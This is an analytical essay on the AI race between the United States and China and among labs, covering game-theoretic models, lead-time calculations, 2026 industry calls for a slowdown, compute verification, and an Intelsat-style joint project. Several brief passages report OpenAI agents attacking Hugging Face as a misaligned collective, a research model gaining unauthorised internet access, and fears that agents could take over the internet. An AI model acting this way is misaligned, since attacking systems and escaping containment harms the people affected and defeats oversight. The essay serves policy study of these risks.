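Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain, *se*/µ, equals the cost, 1/*n*. This gives

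*s* = µ/(*en*)

or complete safety if the result is above 1. More teams or more enmity make everyone less careful. A larger µ makes them more careful, because ability then matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if each team knows its own capability, and if every team knows everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
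|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, half enmity | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take risks. In all three versions the most capable team still wins, as it would if every team were fully careful, but racing makes its victory more dangerous.

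When every team's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. At that level, the second team would gain nothing by cutting its own precautions enough to win. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.4 ahead therefore has a safety level of only 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster.

Under the same rules, the leader of two teams can lose by refusing to cut corners. If it insists on complete safety with a lead of 0.4, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls from 60 to about 40 percent. With a lead of 0.7, the chance of disaster rises instead. The leader could have won with a 30 percent risk, but the follower has to cut so many precautions to overtake it that the risk becomes about 70 percent. In this model, then, losing the lead is most dangerous when the lead was large.

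Nobody can measure µ or *e* for the United States and China, so we can't use these percentages to estimate the real level of danger. The model also treats the race as a single moment, with no time for a follower to copy the leader or for governments to negotiate.

### When only one side holds back

A newer model, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), covers the case of a country that pauses while its rival continues. In the model, two states each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. The winner has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it raced and no chance if it paused. Pausing lowers a state's chance of winning if its rival races.

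Suppose the leader would win 80 percent of the time if both states did the same thing. With a moderate amount of uncertainty about the technology and a winner who takes everything, the paper's formulas give these results:

| | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 15% |
| Only the leader pauses | 65% | 5% |
| Both pause | 80% | 0% |

A leader that pauses alone gives up some of its chance of winning but removes about two-thirds of the danger. Pausing is in its own interest if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 0.27 times as bad as winning would be good. The follower has less to lose and joins the pause only if it puts this ratio at 1.8 or more. When both states put the ratio between these values, the leader pauses and the follower races, which the paper calls "Subversion". If the two states were level, a state would pause alone only if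 it put the ratio at about 2.2 or higher.

A large lead therefore makes restraint more attractive in the newer model, where racing only improves a follower's odds. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a leader that insists on complete safety can lose to any follower less than 1 point behind, because that follower is certain to win if it cuts enough precautions.

"Pausing" is also mild in this model, because a state that pauses can still win. The result is therefore better support for one country adopting strict safety duties than for one country halting completely. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications: there are only two states, each decides once, and the race ends when either succeeds. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

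*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competition between companies within one country. In the model, three labs race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab puts half its compute into research. The transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule that bound all three labs and served their joint interest would lengthen the transition to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 percent.

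If only one lab slowed down that much, its rivals would cut the share of their compute used for research from 50 to 35 percent. They would slow a little because they would be more likely to win anyway and have more to lose in a catastrophe. The risk would fall to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one under the common rule. If the prize for winning were smaller, the rivals could respond to a little restraint by the one lab by speeding up.

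The 75 percent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not an estimate of the actual risk. Gan also fixes each lab's spending on safety and leaves out its income from customers. The model describes labs under one government, which could impose a common rule on them, so the 27 percent figure does not measure what one country's restraint would achieve. The model still suggests that a voluntary pledge by a single lab would be much less effective than a law that also binds its domestic rivals.

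Gan finds one other way to slow the race, which is to have every lab publish its discoveries immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. But foreign rivals would also see the discoveries, so a country that wanted to keep its lead could hardly choose this method.

### How many months would a lead buy?

These models leave out calendar time, but a simple calculation shows how long a lead would last. If the leading country stops with a lead of *L* months, and its rival then moves at a fraction *r* of its usual speed, the lead lasts *L*/*r* months.

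| Lead at the start | Rival keeps its usual speed (*r* = 1) | Rival moves at half speed (*r* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months |

Recent measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models mostly fall between three and seven months, though some are longer.

The leader could slow down instead of stopping. Suppose both countries normally advance at the same speed, and the leader drops to half speed while its rival doesn't slow down. A three-month lead then lasts six months. In that time the leader makes progress that would normally take three months, so it gains three extra months for safety work, the same as if it had stopped. If the rival also drops to half speed, the lead doesn't shrink.

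Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. To gain one year from a three-month lead without falling behind, the United States would have to hold China to a quarter of its usual speed. With a seven-month lead, it would have to hold China to 58 percent for one year, or 29 percent for two. On these figures, the United States cannot gain that much time by acting alone unless China depends heavily on American research or chips.

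This is only an illustration. It treats *r* as constant, although a government that saw a chance to take the lead might spend more, and a lab with nothing left to copy might slow down. It also assumes one rival and one kind of lead, but a country can be seven months ahead in hacking and three months ahead in general ability. It leaves out unreleased models, researchers who leave during the pause, and chips that arrive while training is stopped. In Gan's model, a lab's compute keeps doubling every six months during a pause, so the lab moves faster when it restarts.

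The calculation also leaves out the decision about when to resume development. A government would have to know when its lead was about to run out, and its estimate might be wrong by more than the length of the lead.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

Because a country gains so little time by slowing down alone, most of the year's proposals from inside the industry depended on others slowing down too. The first came in June, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. In a CNN interview reported by Quartz, Clark compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. Anthropic expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

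Favaro and Clark wrote that a coordinated pause would require well-funded labs in several countries to stop on the same terms and be able to check on one another. Someone would also have to decide what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. They wrote that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mostly just change which lab was in front.

The Pacing the Frontier letter followed on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,300 by the end. The signatories came from fiercely competing companies and included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). He thought they wanted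 the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories explicitly accepted that stepping back alone would put any lab at too great a disadvantage. This reasonably describes their incentives, but it also gives each company an excuse to do nothing until the others act.

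In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and said that companies must slow down now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as misaligned, could take over the entire internet.

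He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. He thinks today's models make the extra time useful.

His plan had three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they could check how models were trained as well as the finished products. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

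A slowdown of this kind is much milder than a halt, and Amodei distinguishes between them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and limit the speed of self-improvement. He also called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

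On 6 December Amodei said that the United States should pause AI development only as part of a global pause that included China. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) quotes him as calling the chances of this "very low" and adding "but we should try". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, adds that the pause would have to be verifiable. Amodei thought a looser slowdown was more realistic. Under this approach, democracies would adopt their own controls and constrain China through security measures and export limits, while the Chinese government would restrain its labs because it saw AI as a threat to the Communist Party's power.

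Representative Greg Casar believes that safety duties should not wait for a treaty, and his bill with Bernie Sanders would start a pause at once, whatever other countries did. Amodei's proposed law would also bind American companies whatever China did, so he and Casar disagree less about safety duties than about a pause. A test that delays each model by two weeks uses up at most about a sixth of a three-month lead. An open-ended pause could use up all of it, so China's response matters far more for a pause than for testing.

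Amodei also has a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November, and its new shareholders would lose money if it stopped while competitors continued. That probably makes it hard for him to reach the opposite conclusion, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did alone

Two companies slowed some of their own work in 2026 without waiting for an agreement, and OpenAI did so twice. In August it paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer".

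In the second, broader pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training resumed without a live internet connection. The company described the episode in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

OpenAI paused its most advanced work for eleven days and remained one of the leading labs afterwards, but we can't infer from this how much a long pause would harm a lab. Eleven days is about an eighth of a three-month lead, customers could keep using existing models, and researchers knew they would soon return to work. OpenAI also had to fix a failure of its own, so stopping may have been less harmful than carrying on. A company that paused for a year because of an industry-wide danger would have to persuade investors that its rivals would not take its business.

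Anthropic's measure is smaller but intended to be permanent. At the end of November it announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones. If it introduced four such models in a year, its researchers would spend eight weeks working with the previous version. How much progress Anthropic loses depends on how much better the new model is at research. It loses very little if the difference is small, but if AI is speeding up AI research as much as Amodei believes, a two-week wait could set the company back considerably.

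By early December it was too soon to measure any effect. The 14-day wait shows that Anthropic will accept some disadvantage its competitors don't share, even though it thinks the United States should not pause alone. The wait gives testers time to find dangerous behaviour before a model starts to influence its successors, but it may be too short to reveal problems that appear only after long use.

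Voluntary measures are also easy to withdraw. Quartz reports that Anthropic had already retreated from a pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous. The company blamed a political climate that put national competitiveness above precaution. Labs can use the same reason to abandon other promises, which is a strong argument for putting such limits into law.

### Could inspectors tell whether a rival had stopped?

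An agreement to slow down would need verification, because a country that secretly continued training could take the lead from one that complied. Inspectors could begin by counting chips. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so they could give each chip an identity number before sale, and its owner could report where it was. Huawei and its suppliers would have to open their production records so that inspectors could count China's domestic chips.

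Small errors in counting chips matter more under a low limit on training compute than under a high one. The 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026 were equivalent to about 690,000 Nvidia H100s. If inspectors lost track of 1 percent of them, the missing chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about six weeks, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than a year. An agreement that stopped only the very largest runs could tolerate some missing chips. The much lower limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty leaves almost no room for error.

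Inspectors could also monitor electricity use and waste heat. This would reveal large undeclared sites but give only a rough idea of what is inside them. Epoch AI's satellite study of Huawei's Horinger data centre left the site's computing power uncertain by a factor of almost four.

Inspectors would probably have to enter data centres to find out whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. They could read the computer logs, and they could also repeat the training between two saved versions of a model to check that the declared data and code produce the second version from the first. The main objection is secrecy, because the buildings may hold model weights, customers' private data and military work, and each government would suspect the other's inspectors of spying.

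Anthropic concedes that training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos. It cites the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as evidence that rivals can inspect one another, but adds that such systems took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, objects that the company is proposing an extremely complex form of arms control for a technology that may soon improve itself too quickly for people to follow. The Council imagines cycles of innovation lasting seconds, which is hard to believe while experiments still take time to run on chips. But even at today's pace, an annual inspection would be useless if a rival could erase the leader's advantage in three months.

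Verification could also have side effects. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models firms that compete for a large prize under a shared risk of disaster, and finds that checking on research slows the race at first but makes it less stable near the end. This is probably because a competitor who learns that another is about to finish has nothing to gain by waiting. The result resembles the curse of information in the 2013 model, since both concern knowledge of a rival's progress. Inspectors would reveal less about a country's progress if they reported only whether it was keeping to an agreed limit.

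### Limits on power and chips

Governments could make verification simpler by capping the electricity for new AI data centres. Officials would count grid connections and power stations, which are hard to hide, and would not need to know what any chip was computing. Since 100,000 chips use roughly 150 megawatts, each gigawatt a cap prevented would keep about 670,000 chips out of use. A cap would also deal with a problem in Gan's model, where chips pile up during a pause and allow a sudden burst of progress afterwards.

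A power cap does not affect existing data centres, however, and its effect weakens as chips do more work per watt and developers need less compute for the same result. China would also have reason to reject an equal cap, because Nvidia's chips do more computing per watt than Huawei's, and equal amounts of electricity would preserve the American advantage. An equal limit on compute would instead require the United States to give up most of its lead. The two governments would have to agree on a fair ratio between their limits before setting them.

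Export controls don't require China's consent. They slow a rival by limiting its access to chips, which lowers *r* in the calculation above and may also increase *L*. Anthropic credits them with protecting the democracies' large lead in compute, and Amodei's plan keeps them in place even while the United States seeks an agreement. If they halved China's usual speed, any American pause could last twice as long.

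The main objection is that export controls on chips make an agreement less likely. Beijing has little reason to accept inspections from a government that is trying to keep it behind, and the controls also encourage China to build chips that Washington cannot withhold. Amodei would presumably reply that China has more reason to bargain while it is behind. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a discouraging precedent, since the Soviet Union refused nuclear controls that would have left the United States with the only bombs.

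### An international project on the Intelsat model

A more ambitious way to constrain rivals is to bring them into the same project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases its design on Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and other countries built a worldwide satellite network from 1964. Members would invest in a joint AGI project, share its profits and ban frontier training outside it.

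The proposed founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan also makes essential chips, but the proposal leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Countries that stayed outside but stopped frontier training would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of its equity and the right to trade in AI products. Countries that refused to stop would lose that trade.

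Votes would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52 percent, the other founders together 15 percent, and countries in good standing 10 percent. The project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing a model's weights or setting its basic goals would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

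The design is meant to stop the United States from taking over. Half the data centres would be in other member countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt its model weights and split them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

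The project would not slow AI at first. It would contract the work to existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. The aim is to get far enough ahead to pause for months at a time during the most dangerous stage. Supporters of a purely American project propose the same plan of building a lead and using it up later, but this version adds allies to share the costs and limit American power.

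The greatest weakness is that China would probably not be a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States would refuse to have it. A coalition that controlled the supply of chips and offered China a minor role could look to China like an attempt to defeat it, and might provoke the race or sabotage that the project was meant to prevent. Forethought lists other drawbacks, including bureaucracy, slower decisions and more places from which a spy could steal the weights. A project led by the United Nations would be more likely to include China, but Forethought thinks it would be much harder to create. The proposal is tentative, and Forethought says its details are almost certainly wrong. It wants a workable plan ready in case a crisis suddenly changes what governments will accept.

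### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

The governments have agreed on much less. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two countries took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed the result in his November essay. A hotline could help if an AI system escaped and attacked computers in both countries, because each government could tell the other it had not ordered the attack. But it would not limit training or give either country the right to inspect the other's data centres.

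The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and to prepare verification measures. It also wants other countries' AI institutes to develop the technical skills for this. Both governments could do this work without promising to slow down, and they would learn which inspections they could accept before either had to stop a training run.
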